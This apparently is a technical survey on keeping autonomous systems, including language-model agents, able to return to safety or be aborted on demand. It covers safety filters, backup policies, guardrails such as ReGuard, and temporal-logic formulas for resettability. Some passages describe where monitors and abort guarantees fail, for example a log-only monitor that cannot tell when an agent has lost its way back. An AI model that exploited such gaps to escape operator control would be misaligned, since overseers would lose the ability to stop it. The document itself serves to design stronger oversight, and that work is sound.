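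A safety system could achieve this by intervening all the time. To find out how often it would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route around Munich and analyzed the one with the most interventions. The intended plan at each check was the driver's current steering and acceleration, held constant for six seconds. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed. Pek judged 47 of these failures justified, 26 of them because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the program did not yet include the right-of-way rules and predicted that other cars would turn across the driver's path.

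The guarantee, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls "legal safety", holds only if others behave lawfully. On the Munich drive, a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road, and the program could not find a new trajectory that stopped the car in its lane. The human driver passed the pedestrian by steering partly into the oncoming lane. Researchers have since used the same approach with newer planners. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, uses fail-safe trajectories that end in invariably safe states to guard a language model's driving decisions.

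### Returning to a lower level of risk

Pek's system guarantees that the car can return to safety, whereas Nigam and Talcott study systems that must return whenever the risk rises. In a runtime-assurance system, a monitor watches an unverified controller, such as one based on machine learning, and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the risk becomes too high. Nigam and Talcott use four levels of risk: "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The trusted controller takes over when the system goes from "safer" to "safe".

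For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the levels depend on the spare distance, which is the distance to the crossing minus the distance the car needs to stop. In one version, "safer" means at least three seconds' travel to spare, "safe" at least two and "unsafe" at least one. A car going 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop, so it is "safer" at 36.25 m or more from the crossing and "bad" at less than 16.25 m.

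A system is recoverable in their sense if it meets two requirements. It must never become "bad", even between two of the monitor's checks. And whenever it is at the "safe" level, then *t* checks later it must be at "safer" or better. It may pass through "unsafe" on the way, so here too the definition of "bad", not the deadline, limits the harm.

The system does not have to stay at "safer" forever, because the unverified controller may take it out of that state and trigger another recovery. Nigam and Talcott prove that verifying one recovery period covers all future ones, provided that the monitor checks often enough to catch every "bad" state and never misses a passage through "safe".

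They automated these proofs with a program that searches for a counterexample among all the speeds, distances and accelerations allowed in a scenario. The monitor checked every 0.1 seconds. At the pedestrian crossing, all three setups tested with a deadline of four checks failed, while three of the seven tested with a deadline of five checks passed.

In Nigam and Talcott's car-following example, meeting a tight deadline required either a very aggressive safety controller or a milder assumption about how hard the vehicle ahead would brake. When that vehicle might brake at up to 5 m/s², the proof failed for deadlines of two, three and four checks. It succeeded for two checks only with the aggressive controller. When they assumed braking of no more than 2 m/s², the car could recover within two checks without that controller.

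## Does holding a backup plan ready make a system stoppable on demand?

A recoverable set contains the states from which a backup policy would work. To keep the system in that set while another controller performs the task, engineers use a safety filter, a program that sits between the task controller and the machine and changes commands only when necessary. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three filters that use the same components: a constraint set, a smaller safe set, and a backup policy that should reach the safe set within a fixed time. With an exact model and a suitable starting state, all three keep the system within its constraints forever, but they differ in what happens when someone presses an abort button.

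### Three ways to keep a backup available

A backup control barrier function measures how close the backup policy would come to breaking a rule if it took over now. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the predicted path and at its end. It then picks the command closest to the task controller's that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

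where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

For the car that can brake at 5 m/s², with full braking as its backup policy, *h* is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. Suppose *α*(*h*) = *h*, with time in seconds, so that a margin of *h* metres may shrink by at most *h* metres per second. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, the car has a margin of 20 m. Holding its speed shrinks that margin at 20 m/s, the most the filter allows. At the same speed but 50 m from the wall, the filter would make the car brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m the car would have to brake fully.

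Chen and colleagues prove that a permitted command always exists while the margin is zero or more, because the backup policy's own command satisfies the condition. A filter based only on the distance to the wall would not guarantee this, since no command can prevent a collision once a car reaches the wall at speed.

In model predictive shielding (Bastani, 2019, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*), a filter simulates one step of the task controller and then the backup policy from the resulting state. If the simulated backup policy reaches the safe set in time without breaking a rule, the filter applies the task controller's command unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's command.

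Bastani's example is a walking robot that should run as fast as possible without falling. Its backup policy has a recovery part, which brings the robot to a standstill, and an equilibrium part, which keeps it upright there. Without the recovery part, the robot could never start moving, because its recoverable set would contain only states in which it stands still. The recovery part can be a neural network with no guarantee of its own, since the filter simulates it before relying on it. If the simulation takes too long, the filter treats the test as failed and uses the backup. The robot does not have to stop completely after an intervention, because the task controller regains control as soon as the test succeeds.

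The gatekeeper filter simulates switching from the task controller to the backup policy at many different times up to a horizon, and keeps the latest switching time that works. The committed trajectory follows the task controller until that time and the backup policy afterwards. At later updates the filter looks for a new trajectory, and if it finds none, the system keeps following the old one. Agrawal and Panagou (2025) prove in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* that checking this trajectory until it reaches the safe set is enough to guarantee that it stays safe forever, because the backup policy then keeps the system in that set.

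Shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time, the next update. Kim and colleagues use this to prove that gatekeeper lets the task controller run in every state where shielding does, and possibly in others.

### Safe now, stoppable later

If the model is exact and the system starts in a recoverable state, a backup control barrier function never lets the margin become negative. It follows from the definitions that the backup policy would work at every moment.

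With shielding, an abort would work at every update, because either the test has shown that the next state is recoverable or the backup policy has moved the system along a path that already leads to safety. Between updates the state may briefly be unrecoverable, so an abort may have to wait for the next update. In the traffic and hallway simulations by Kim and colleagues, that wait is at most 0.05 seconds.

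The gatekeeper filter guarantees only that the backup policy will work from the state at the switching time, so the policy might fail if it took over before then.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road 6 m wide at 1 m/s, and the next car is ten seconds away. The backup policy is to stand still, and the safe set is anywhere off the road. Shielding keeps the robot on the sidewalk, because standing still would no longer be safe once it stepped into the road. With a long enough horizon, gatekeeper lets it cross, because it can stand still on the other side after six seconds. If an operator presses the abort button halfway and the robot stops immediately, the car hits it. The certified plan at that point is to keep walking for three more seconds, so the robot is safe throughout the crossing only if nobody stops it in the road.

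### A hallway and a highway

Kim and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and starts again from the left each time it reaches the far end. The task controller drives straight for the goal. The backup policy drives to the pocket and waits there, or stays at the goal if the robot is already there. Both places belong to the safe set, which the backup policy has 12 seconds to reach. Gatekeeper can run the task controller for up to 10 seconds before switching to the backup policy.

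In the highway test, a car drives at 10 m/s along a straight road with five lanes. Its own lane is clear, another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and a lane further over is empty. The backup policy has 3 seconds to move the car into that empty lane, and gatekeeper's horizon is 6 seconds. The table gives the share of time each filter left the task controller's command unchanged, averaged over five runs with random starting conditions.

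| Filter | Hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |

With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed, then left and reached the goal. With the other filters, it retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. On the highway, every car completed the course, but shielding and the barrier function caused unnecessary lane changes.

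The percentages may overstate how intrusive the barrier function is. It can adjust a command slightly, whereas shielding replaces the command entirely, but the measure counts both as interventions. This way of counting does not explain the failure to reach the hallway goal as easily.

### The price of stopping, or of a bad backup?

With the backup policy fixed, some of the gap results from requiring that the system be able to stop on demand. Any filter that switches between the task controller and this backup policy and requires a recoverable state at every update must forbid every step that shielding forbids. Such a step would either break a rule or end in an unrecoverable state. Adding this requirement to gatekeeper would turn it into shielding, and the hallway robot would again fail to reach its goal.

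The requirement is restrictive partly because the backup policy is poor. Once the hallway robot is too far from the pocket to return before the obstacle comes, it may still have time to reach the goal, which is also in the safe set. But the backup policy doesn't use the goal as a refuge until the robot is already there. A policy that sent the robot to whichever refuge it could reach in time would make more of the hallway recoverable, and shielding might then let the robot through.

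The highway backup is even odder, because its only retreat crosses a lane with another vehicle in it while the car's own lane is clear. If the backup policy braked in lane, shielding would probably rarely need to intervene. Likewise, if the delivery robot walked to the nearer curb instead of standing still, it would be within three seconds of safety anywhere on the road. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a poor backup policy shrinks the recoverable region, but they did not repeat these tests with better ones. Their figures therefore show the penalty for on-demand stopping with these backup policies, and the penalty with good ones could be much lower.

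Agrawal and Panagou propose measuring part of the loss with a penalty on every departure from the task controller's plan. A committed trajectory follows that plan until the switch, so its whole penalty arises afterward. The penalty can be computed during operation, and it is an upper limit on how much worse the trajectory is than the best possible one. If the backup trajectory from each switching point has the lowest penalty available, choosing the best switching time gives the best trajectory overall. When the search for the switching time is exact, any remaining loss must therefore come from the backup trajectories.

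This comparison does not measure how much performance a system loses when it must be able to stop immediately, because the best trajectory in the comparison only has to end in the safe set. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare an unrestricted planner with shielding that uses the best backup policy they could build.

### Aborting from a committed plan

An operator can still abort a system that uses gatekeeper if the order means "keep the committed trajectory and do not look for a new one". In the hallway, the robot then reaches the pocket or the goal within 22 seconds, with at most 10 seconds under the task controller and 12 under the backup policy. Without such an order, each new search may postpone the switch to the backup policy. On the highway, the average certified switching time was 6 seconds, the whole horizon, so new searches kept postponing the switch as the car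 drove.

Switching at the earliest time that works would be better. Kim and colleagues propose a parallel version of gatekeeper that tests all the switching times on its list at once, including zero. This cut the average computing time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds. The same results could drive a light on the operator's panel that shows whether an immediate abort would succeed. When it would not, the abort depends on the task controller working correctly for a few more seconds, which is a problem if the operator wants to abort because that controller is malfunctioning.

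One drone controller's abort procedure has a similar delay. In *Towards safe and optimal flight*, Bertoni, Piccina and colleagues (2026) simulate a drone with six tilted propellers. As it flies, it repeatedly plans the next 1.2 seconds in 60 steps of 20 milliseconds. Every plan must end in a state from which the drone can stop without hitting anything. A neural network trained on 200,000 samples estimates the highest speed from which it can do so, given the drone's orientation, direction of motion and the box of free space around it.

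If the controller finds no acceptable plan, the drone continues with the last one and counts the steps. If the controller finds a new plan before the count reaches 60, normal flight resumes. Otherwise the drone flies to the end of the old plan and only then begins the abort maneuver, a newly computed path to a standstill. It might be able to stop sooner, but the procedure relies on the planned final state.

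In this design, a failed search triggers the abort without any human request. If an operator's button started the same procedure, the maneuver might begin up to 1.2 seconds later, and a drone flying at 3 m/s would cover 3.6 m in that time. The controller needs the procedure because the estimated set of stoppable states is not necessarily control-invariant, so having an acceptable plan now does not guarantee one at the next step. In the simulation, the drone flew around fixed blocks and reached its target, with an average computing time of 1 millisecond, but a successful flight gives little evidence about how well the abort maneuver works.

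### When halting is not an available fallback

For AI agents built on language models, the usual backup policy is to refuse. A guardrail, a program that screens the agent's outputs, blocks a dangerous action and puts nothing in its place. Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) that refusing can itself cause harm. For example, if an AI refuses to steer a car that is speeding toward an obstacle, the car crashes.

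Their alternative, ReGuard, trains the monitor and the fallback policy together. It is a small language model that learns by trial and error in a simulator. For each action the agent might take, it estimates how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. When the estimate for the agent's chosen action is negative, ReGuard replaces that action with the one that has the highest estimate. Since the same estimate triggers the alarm and selects the response, the alarm should come while the response still has time to work.

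Pandya and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that travels at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles. Every half second, the agent steers left, right or straight ahead. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached the end safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller with access to the simulation's exact state and 39.5% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting.

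They also had guardrails supervise three other language models driving simulated cars. One guardrail, modeled on an existing system called LlamaGuard, stopped the run when it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, an option that a moving car does not have. No more cars reached the finish with this guardrail than without supervision. Replacing the stop with a trained recovery policy did not help much, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and often reacted too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers.

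Doing nothing can also fail in an online shop. In another test, the agent had to bring a shopping cart below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the small model that ReGuard was built from succeeded from five.

Sometimes the fallback has to work through a person. In one test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, and did so only when it judged the driver's own choice unsafe. The researchers had given it the correct steering choice, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, but more than a third of the runs still did not succeed.

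These experiments show that halting can be the wrong fallback, but they don't measure how often it is. The simulated car has no brakes, so stopping was never an option in the test. The results also show a weakness in learned backups. ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback would fail, and Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that ReGuard will prevent failures.

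Their driving fallback also isn't designed to call off a trip. Its training rewards reaching the finish as well as avoiding crashes, so it keeps the car safe by completing the course. A passenger who no longer wanted to go to the finish would need a different fallback, trained to stop the car somewhere else.

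## Which temporal-logic formula says that safety is always reachable?

Recoverable sets suit machines with positions and speeds, but engineers usually write requirements for software and digital hardware in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli introduced this logic to computer science in 1977. The operator G ("always") means a statement is true now and at every later moment, and F ("eventually") means it is true now or at some later moment.

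The operators soon caused confusion, which *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Lamport, 1980) traced to two views of the future. In linear time, every statement is about the one future that will actually happen. If it is false that an aircraft will never land, then it will land at some point, so "eventually" and "not never" mean the same thing. In branching time, which considers all possible futures, "eventually landed" requires a landing in every future, while "not never landed" requires a landing in at least one. If the crew may either land or circle forever, "not never landed" is true but "eventually landed" is false.

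Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, describes the same contrast as two views of a system. On the linear view, a system is a set of runs, each an infinite sequence of states, and it satisfies a linear-time formula if all its runs do. On the branching view, the system is a tree that forks wherever more than one thing can happen next. Formulas about the tree use two more letters, A for "on all continuations" and E for "on at least one". For the circling aircraft, EF landed is true and AF landed is false. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, defined the language CTL*, in which A or E can precede any linear-time formula.

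### Four meanings of "always eventually safe"

The phrase "always eventually safe" can stand for at least four formulas, where "safe" means that the state belongs to the safe set.

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GF safe | Every run returns to a safe state again and again, without end |
| G(abort → F safe) | In every run, a safe state follows each abort request |
| AG EF safe | From every reachable state, at least one continuation leads to a safe state |
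| AG ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F safe | From every reachable state, the agent can make sure of reaching a safe state, whatever others do |

A plan can satisfy any of these without being abortable in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a cable car never stops, and its cabin passes over a station platform every ten minutes with the doors locked. If the safe states are those in which the cabin is over a platform, every run satisfies GF safe, but nobody can end the ride. The formula also doesn't limit the wait for a safe state. It would still hold if the trips between stations took one hour, then two, then four, and so on.

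G(abort → F safe) is a response property, meaning that whenever one event occurs, another follows. Suppose a demolition crew has wired a building, and the safe states are those with no live explosives. The owner calls off the job, but the crew ignores the call and blows up the building, leaving no live explosives. A safe state has followed the request, so the formula is true, although the request had no effect.

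A disconnected abort button satisfies the same formula, because no request ever reaches the system. Hillel Wayne, a consultant in formal methods, describes this problem in *Proving What's Possible* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Computer Things. The requirement that a program always leaves its "Retry" state holds trivially if the program never enters that state, so Wayne also checks that the program can reach it.

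AG EF safe is a possibility property. Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov (2017), in *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis*, call AG EF reset the "resettability property", meaning that there is always a way to reach the reset state. For a boat drifting on a lake without oars or an engine, AG EF ashore is true if the wind could blow the boat ashore from every point on the water. But the people on board cannot decide to go ashore, and the wind may keep them on the water forever.

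Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, separates the agent's choices from everyone else's. The boat fails AG ⟨⟨crew⟩⟩F ashore if the crew has no oars. The formula must also have the right party in the brackets. The pilot of a chartered plane may be able to land from every point of the flight, but the company that chartered it cannot call off the trip if the pilot has switched off the radio. If operators want to be able to abort a plan, the brackets should contain the operators and any equipment that reliably obeys them.

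GF safe is the strictest of the four. A plan that satisfies it also satisfies the others, because every continuation returns to safety whatever anyone does. The response property implies the possibility property if somebody can still press the abort button from every reachable state, because pressing it then leads to safety.

For a model with finitely many states, a computer can check AG EF safe by working backward. It starts with the safe states and repeatedly adds every state that has at least one possible next state already in the collection. When no more can be added, it checks whether the collection contains every state the plan may reach. To check AG ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F safe, it instead adds states using the recursion for returning to the safe set by a deadline, without the constraint set, until no more can be added, so this second formula is the return condition without its deadline.

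### Why linear time cannot express the possibility

Suppose a robot drives laps in a flooded tunnel with one exit to dry ground. After each lap it either drives another or takes the exit, and once on dry ground it stays there. The robot can reach dry ground from every state, so AG EF dry is true. If the exit is walled up, the robot can only drive laps, and AG EF dry is false.

No linear-time formula is equivalent to AG EF dry, which is true of the open tunnel and false of the walled-up one. The walled-up tunnel has a single run, endless laps, which is also a run of the open tunnel. If every run of the open tunnel satisfies a linear-time formula, so does the only run of the walled-up tunnel, and the formula is true of both.

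This matters in practice because most programs for checking such formulas now use linear time, as Bloem and colleagues point out. Alloy and TLA+, the two languages Wayne mainly uses, have no operator for possibility. An engineer can still show that a program can reach some state at least once by asking the tool to prove that the state never occurs. If the tool finds a counterexample, the state is reachable. This method can't show that reaching the state is always possible.

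The proof shows that no single formula works for every system, but one can still prove that safety is always reachable in a particular system. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) gives a method for such proofs and applies it to two counters, *x* and *y*, that start at zero. At each step, *x* goes up or down by one, except that when *x* is zero, *y* may do so instead. In many runs, *y* never reaches 17. To show that it always could, Lamport adds the rule that, from some moment on, *x* moves only toward zero, *y* moves only toward 17 once *x* is zero, and the counters do not stop before they get there.

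Every run that obeys this rule reaches 17, and any run of the original system, cut off at any point, can continue in a way that obeys the rule. So 17 is always reachable. The added rule serves the same purpose as a backup policy, since it proves that there is a way back even if nobody follows it.

### Losing the exit in the details

Designers often start with an abstract plan that leaves choices open, then fill in the details. A common test is whether the abstract plan allows every run of the detailed version. If it does, the detailed version inherits every linear-time property of the plan, since removing runs cannot make such a property false. However, it may not inherit AG EF safe. For example, a robot that always drives another lap passes this test for the plan "drive another lap or leave", even though it never leaves.

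Suppose a software agent's abstract plan is to move a company's files to a new server and, after each file, either continue or restore the old arrangement. Engineers prove that restoring is always possible. A programmer then writes a loop that always continues, without the code for restoring. The plan allows every run of the program, so the program passes the test, but the company can no longer undo the move.

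Implementation details also add states. Moving a file is one step in the plan, but the program may copy the file, delete the original and update the index in three separate steps. The proof about the plan does not cover the states between these steps.

Wayne mentions in passing that refinement, or filling in details, does not preserve possibility. Lamport suggests that possibility properties need proof only for a model of an actual implementation, not for a high-level specification. If engineers prove at the planning stage that an abortable plan can always reach safety, they therefore have to repeat the proof for the version that will run, and again after any change that removes an option.

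Bloem and colleagues also give a way to handle AG EF reset with a linear-time formula when a program builds a system automatically from its specification. Their systems accept every input in every state, so a system may ignore a button but can't prevent anyone from pressing it. The method adds outputs that indicate which inputs would lead to the reset state. The formula can then require the system to reach that state whenever it receives those inputs.

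For an operator, this would be like a panel that always shows which buttons to press to get out. The requirement is now a linear-time formula, so a more detailed version of the system that keeps the panel and still accepts every input also keeps the way out. This does not contradict the proof about the tunnel, because the formula refers to outputs that the original system did not have.

The extra outputs may make the system larger. In tests, the method was faster than a specialized program when the specification contained few requirements of this kind. The method treats all inputs alike. If the wind is one of the inputs, the panel on the drifting boat might show only "wait for a west wind", which would not help a crew that wants to go ashore now.

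### Is it worth knowing that something is possible?

Lamport doubts that possibility properties tell anyone much about a real system. For example, there is little point in proving that a user can press the Q key and that a *q* may then appear on the screen. Everyone knows that the user can press the key, and knowing only that the letter might appear is not much help. It is enough to prove that no *q* appears unless somebody types one, and that a *q* eventually appears if somebody does.

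Lamport values possibility properties as a way to check the model. If users can never press Q in the model, the model is wrong, and a proof about what happens after they press it is worthless. Lamport (2025) adds in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that knowing something might happen has almost no practical use without knowing how probable it is.

For aborting, this advice would mean proving the response property and using possibility only to confirm that operators in the model can press the button. Doing this would catch the disconnected button and give a stronger result than AG EF safe, since a safe state would have to follow every request.

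Wayne agrees that possibility is generally less useful than the other kinds of requirement but thinks it is sometimes important. Wayne's favorite example is a man who can't shut down his computer because System Preferences interrupts the shutdown.

This man needs there to be, from every state, some sequence of clicks that turns the computer off. This is a possibility, and he does not need to know its probability, because he chooses the clicks. A response property, which says that the computer eventually shuts down whenever he requests it, would be too strict. The computer may reasonably show a prompt about an unsaved document, and he may then decide to keep working.

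Lamport's objection is therefore strong against the drifting boat, where the wind determines the outcome, but weak against a shutdown the user controls. AG EF off does not distinguish between the two cases, and would be true even of a computer that shuts down only when its battery happens to fail. AG ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F off is closer to what the man wants, and it answers the objection because it requires that he can always bring about the shutdown, not merely that one might happen.

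### Promises that no observation can refute

Lamport distinguishes a program's safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from its liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Safety in this sense need not involve any danger. For example, "the program never halts with a wrong answer" is a safety property, and "the program eventually halts" is a liveness property.

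Under the definitions in Lamport's book, a run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point. Any finite beginning of a run can continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property, so no finite record can show that a liveness property has been violated.

Suppose an airline promises that a recalled aircraft will eventually land. If tankers can refuel it in the air, it can circle for years without the airline breaking its promise, because it may still land later. If the airline promises a landing within 30 minutes of the recall, it has broken its promise if the aircraft is still in the air after 30 minutes. Adding a deadline therefore turns a liveness property into a safety property.

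Lamport admits that liveness is useless in theory, since a program that eventually halts may take a billion years, but it is useful in practice because a program that never halts will not halt soon enough. Proving that a program eventually halts is often easier than proving that it halts by a certain time, and the proof shows what the program has to do before it can finish. For an abort procedure, such a proof can rule out the worst designs before anyone has measured how long each step takes.

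AG EF safe is harder to check by observation than either type, because it is a property of the whole tree of possible runs, not of a single run. The record of a run in which nobody shut down the machine does not show whether anybody could have. A monitor that has only the log of an agent's actions therefore can't detect when the agent has lost its last way back to a safe state. For that, it needs a model of what else could have happened. Operators can also test an abort, but a successful test is evidence only about the state in which they ran it.

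Even a proof that a plan meets its deadline may depend on a possibility property. Suppose the recall comes at noon, and the clock in the model advances to 12:15, then 12:20, 12:22:30, 12:24 and so on, always approaching 12:30 but never reaching it. The aircraft never misses its 12:30 deadline, even though it never lands. Lamport calls such runs Zeno behaviors. They cannot happen in reality, but a faulty model may allow only Zeno behaviors, and every deadline then holds in it simply because the clock never reaches the deadline. Engineers can guard against this by checking that time can always advance, which Lamport counts as an important possibility property.

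### Recovering in time and staying recovered

None of the four formulas requires the system to remain safe after it arrives. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add both a deadline and a minimum stay. They use signal temporal logic, a linear-time logic for measured quantities such as height and speed, in which each operator can have a time limit. Their formula, with "safe" as the condition to restore, is

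(not safe) U[0, *α*] G[0, *β*) safe,

where U means "until". The system may be unsafe at first, but within time *α* it must become safe and then stay safe for at least time *β*.

The motivating example is a self-driving car that should keep to its lane. "Always in the lane" is too strict, because another vehicle may briefly force it out. "Eventually in the lane" is too weak, because the car could return and immediately leave again. Requiring a return after every departure is also too weak, because the car could weave in and out forever.

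Unlike the formula with "until", F[0, *α*] G[0, *β*) safe allows false starts. Suppose a drone has four seconds to get back over its pad and must stay there for four. It arrives after one second, drifts off at three, returns at four and then stays. This satisfies F[0, 4] G[0, 4) safe, because the second arrival is in time and lasts. It fails the formula with "until", because that formula applies only to the first arrival, after which the drone stayed for just two seconds.

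Chen, Lin and colleagues also score each recovery with a pair of numbers, the time left before the deadline and how much longer than *β* the system stayed recovered. If the drone arrives after three seconds and stays for five, it scores (1, 1). The false start scores (3, −2). A recovery that meets both limits always ranks above one that misses either. Some pairs have no natural order, such as (2, 5) and (3, 3), where the first recovery lasts longer and the second is quicker. The method keeps both pairs so that the user can decide whether speed or duration matters more.

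One test of this used a simulated drone that delivered packages to two rooftops in a 130-second flight. The load made the drone spiral as it climbed, and it repeatedly came closer to a building than the permitted 1.5 m. It had to recover within four seconds and then keep its distance for at least four seconds. The result depended heavily on what counted as a recovery. If recovery meant keeping its distance for the rest of the flight, the drone took 77.3 seconds and was 73.3 seconds late. If each close approach counted separately, the slowest recovery took 4.25 seconds, which was 0.25 seconds late, and the drone then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds.

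Chen, Lin and colleagues regard the mission as resilient overall because the shortfalls in the separate scores are small. But the drone was too slow by the limits they had set, and a quarter of a second may matter near a building.

In another simulation, 30 artificial birds had to stay together as a flock while random shoves scattered 20 of them during three 50-second periods. The flock had to regroup within 30 seconds and then stay together for at least 30 seconds. In one of the worst episodes, it missed the deadline, taking 72.7 seconds to regroup, but met the second requirement by staying together for about 47 seconds, until the next round of shoves began.

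Each score describes a single recorded run, so it can reveal a poor recovery but cannot prove that every recovery will be good. The formula also measures time from when the system becomes unsafe, not from when somebody aborts the plan. To adapt it, an engineer can require G(abort → *R*), where *R* is the formula with the two time limits. After every abort request, the system must then reach the safe set within *α* and stay there for *β*. As with any response property, the engineer must check separately that operators can make the request.

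The two limits can conflict. In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022), a car that has left its lane can steer back sharply, but it may then overshoot and leave on the other side. If it steers back gently, it returns later but stays in the lane longer. For systems with linear equations of motion, the paper's controller computes the full range of best compromises, and a separate rule picks one at each step.

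The right *β* for an abort depends on what happens afterward. If a technician needs ten minutes to reach a machine and secure it, the machine has to stay safe for at least ten minutes after it stops. If nobody is coming, the machine has to stay safe forever, so it must end in a control-invariant set.

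## Where do the formal readings disagree about the same plan?

Suppose a software agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. It asks for a lock that keeps other programs from reorganizing the database at the same time. It then freezes all changes while it copies the records, switches the customers' traffic over, deletes the old store and completes the new one. The migration has six states:

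- **Idle.** The old database is running normally and the agent has nothing under way.
- **Waiting.** Another program crashed while holding the lock, so nobody will ever release it. The agent cannot withdraw its request, but customers notice nothing.
- **Frozen.** The agent has the lock and spends 20 minutes copying the records, which nobody can change in the meantime. Lifting the freeze takes two minutes. A freeze that lasts an hour does harm, because orders go missing.
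- **Switching.** Traffic is moving to the new database in a single step that nobody can halt. Either it succeeds, and the old store is deleted at once, or the company loses records.
- **Deleted.** Some records now exist only in temporary storage. The agent needs 40 minutes to write them to the new database, and the company loses them if the work ceases.
- **Done.** The new database is complete and running normally.

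The safe set consists of idle and done, and the deadline for an abort is 30 minutes. In the first four columns of the table, the agent keeps working and acts as well as it can. In the last column, it goes silent, taking no further action while everything else carries on.

| State | Can harm be avoided forever? | Can safety be reached with luck? | Can safety be forced? | Can it be forced within 30 minutes? | Is silence harmless? |
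|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switching | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deleted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Done | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two columns are the same. Each column contains at least one "no", and the migration may pass through any of these states, so the migration as a whole fails all five tests.

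### The lock, the switch and the deleted store

The waiting state is in the viability kernel because the records are safe while the agent waits for the lock and will remain so. But no continuation leads from it to idle or done, so AG EF safe is false of any plan that can reach it. An operator who calls off the migration at this point does no harm, but the agent still never reaches idle or done.

The traffic switch has the opposite pattern. EF safe is true because one outcome leads to done. But the agent can't influence which outcome occurs, and the other one loses records, so the state is outside the kernel. Even a successful switch would miss the deadline, because 40 minutes of work follow it.

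Once the old store is deleted, the agent can guarantee safety only by finishing the job, which takes ten minutes longer than the deadline allows. With a 45-minute deadline, the state after deletion would pass.

The frozen state passes every test that assumes the agent keeps working, because the agent can lift the freeze in two minutes. If the agent crashes or somebody shuts it down, the freeze stays in place and causes harm within the hour.

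Software can find some of these problems before the migration runs. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines a fault as an action that may take the system out of the viability kernel. One of the paper's methods finds the states outside the kernel by working backward from failure, as the deletion procedure does. In the migration, the fault is the decision to start the switch. The method would delete the switching state and then stop, because an agent in the frozen state can still lift the freeze.

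The same method would not flag the lock request, although that step may leave the agent with no way back. To catch this, engineers also have to test whether the agent can reach safety with luck.

The failures need different repairs. If the lock request expires after five minutes, the system can return from waiting to idle. If the company keeps the old store up to date until engineers have checked the new one, they can reverse a bad switch. Deleting the old store only after the last record is in permanent storage removes the 40-minute commitment.

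### Which tests imply which

Some combinations of answers can never occur. These implications hold for any plan:

1. **If safety can be forced by a deadline, it can be forced, and if it can be forced, it can be reached with luck.** A way of acting that succeeds against every disturbance also succeeds against any particular one.
2. **If safety can be forced, harm can be avoided forever.** The argument that Chen and colleagues give for recoverable sets works without a deadline too.
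3. **If silence is harmless, harm can be avoided forever.** The agent only has to do nothing.

The second implication needs two conditions. The more important one is that the system must be able to stay in the safe set, which the raft at the jetty could not do. A new database on a non-renewable trial license would also fail this condition if the supplier erases everything after a month. Planning software often takes the condition for granted, because a plan ends when it reaches its goal. Schmalz and Jain make it explicit by giving every goal state an action that leads back to the same state. For a real database, somebody has to check that such an action exists.

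The other condition is that the way back breaks no safety rule. If "idle" meant only that a database is running normally with no work under way, an agent could force that state by wiping both stores and starting an empty database. AG ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F safe would allow this, so engineers have to add the constraint set to the test.

The third implication requires the agent to have the option of doing nothing. Software usually has this option, but a controller may have to send its motors some command at every step.

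In a model with finitely many states, a policy that avoids harm forever must reach the safe set if the system cannot return to an earlier state without passing through that set. An endless run through finitely many states must repeat one, so it must enter the safe set. An aircraft in flight cannot repeat a state because it keeps burning fuel, so it must land to avoid harm forever. An agent waiting for a lock repeats the same state every minute, so it can avoid harm forever without reaching safety.

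In the table, safety can be forced from exactly those states where harm is avoidable and safety is reachable with luck, but this is a coincidence. Suppose the program holding the lock is still running, belongs to another team, and uses the lock on and off. The agent can withdraw its request only when the lock is free, and it tries once a minute. It can wait without harm, and with luck it will get back to idle, but it cannot force this because the lock may be busy at every attempt.

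### When "eventually" comes with a bound

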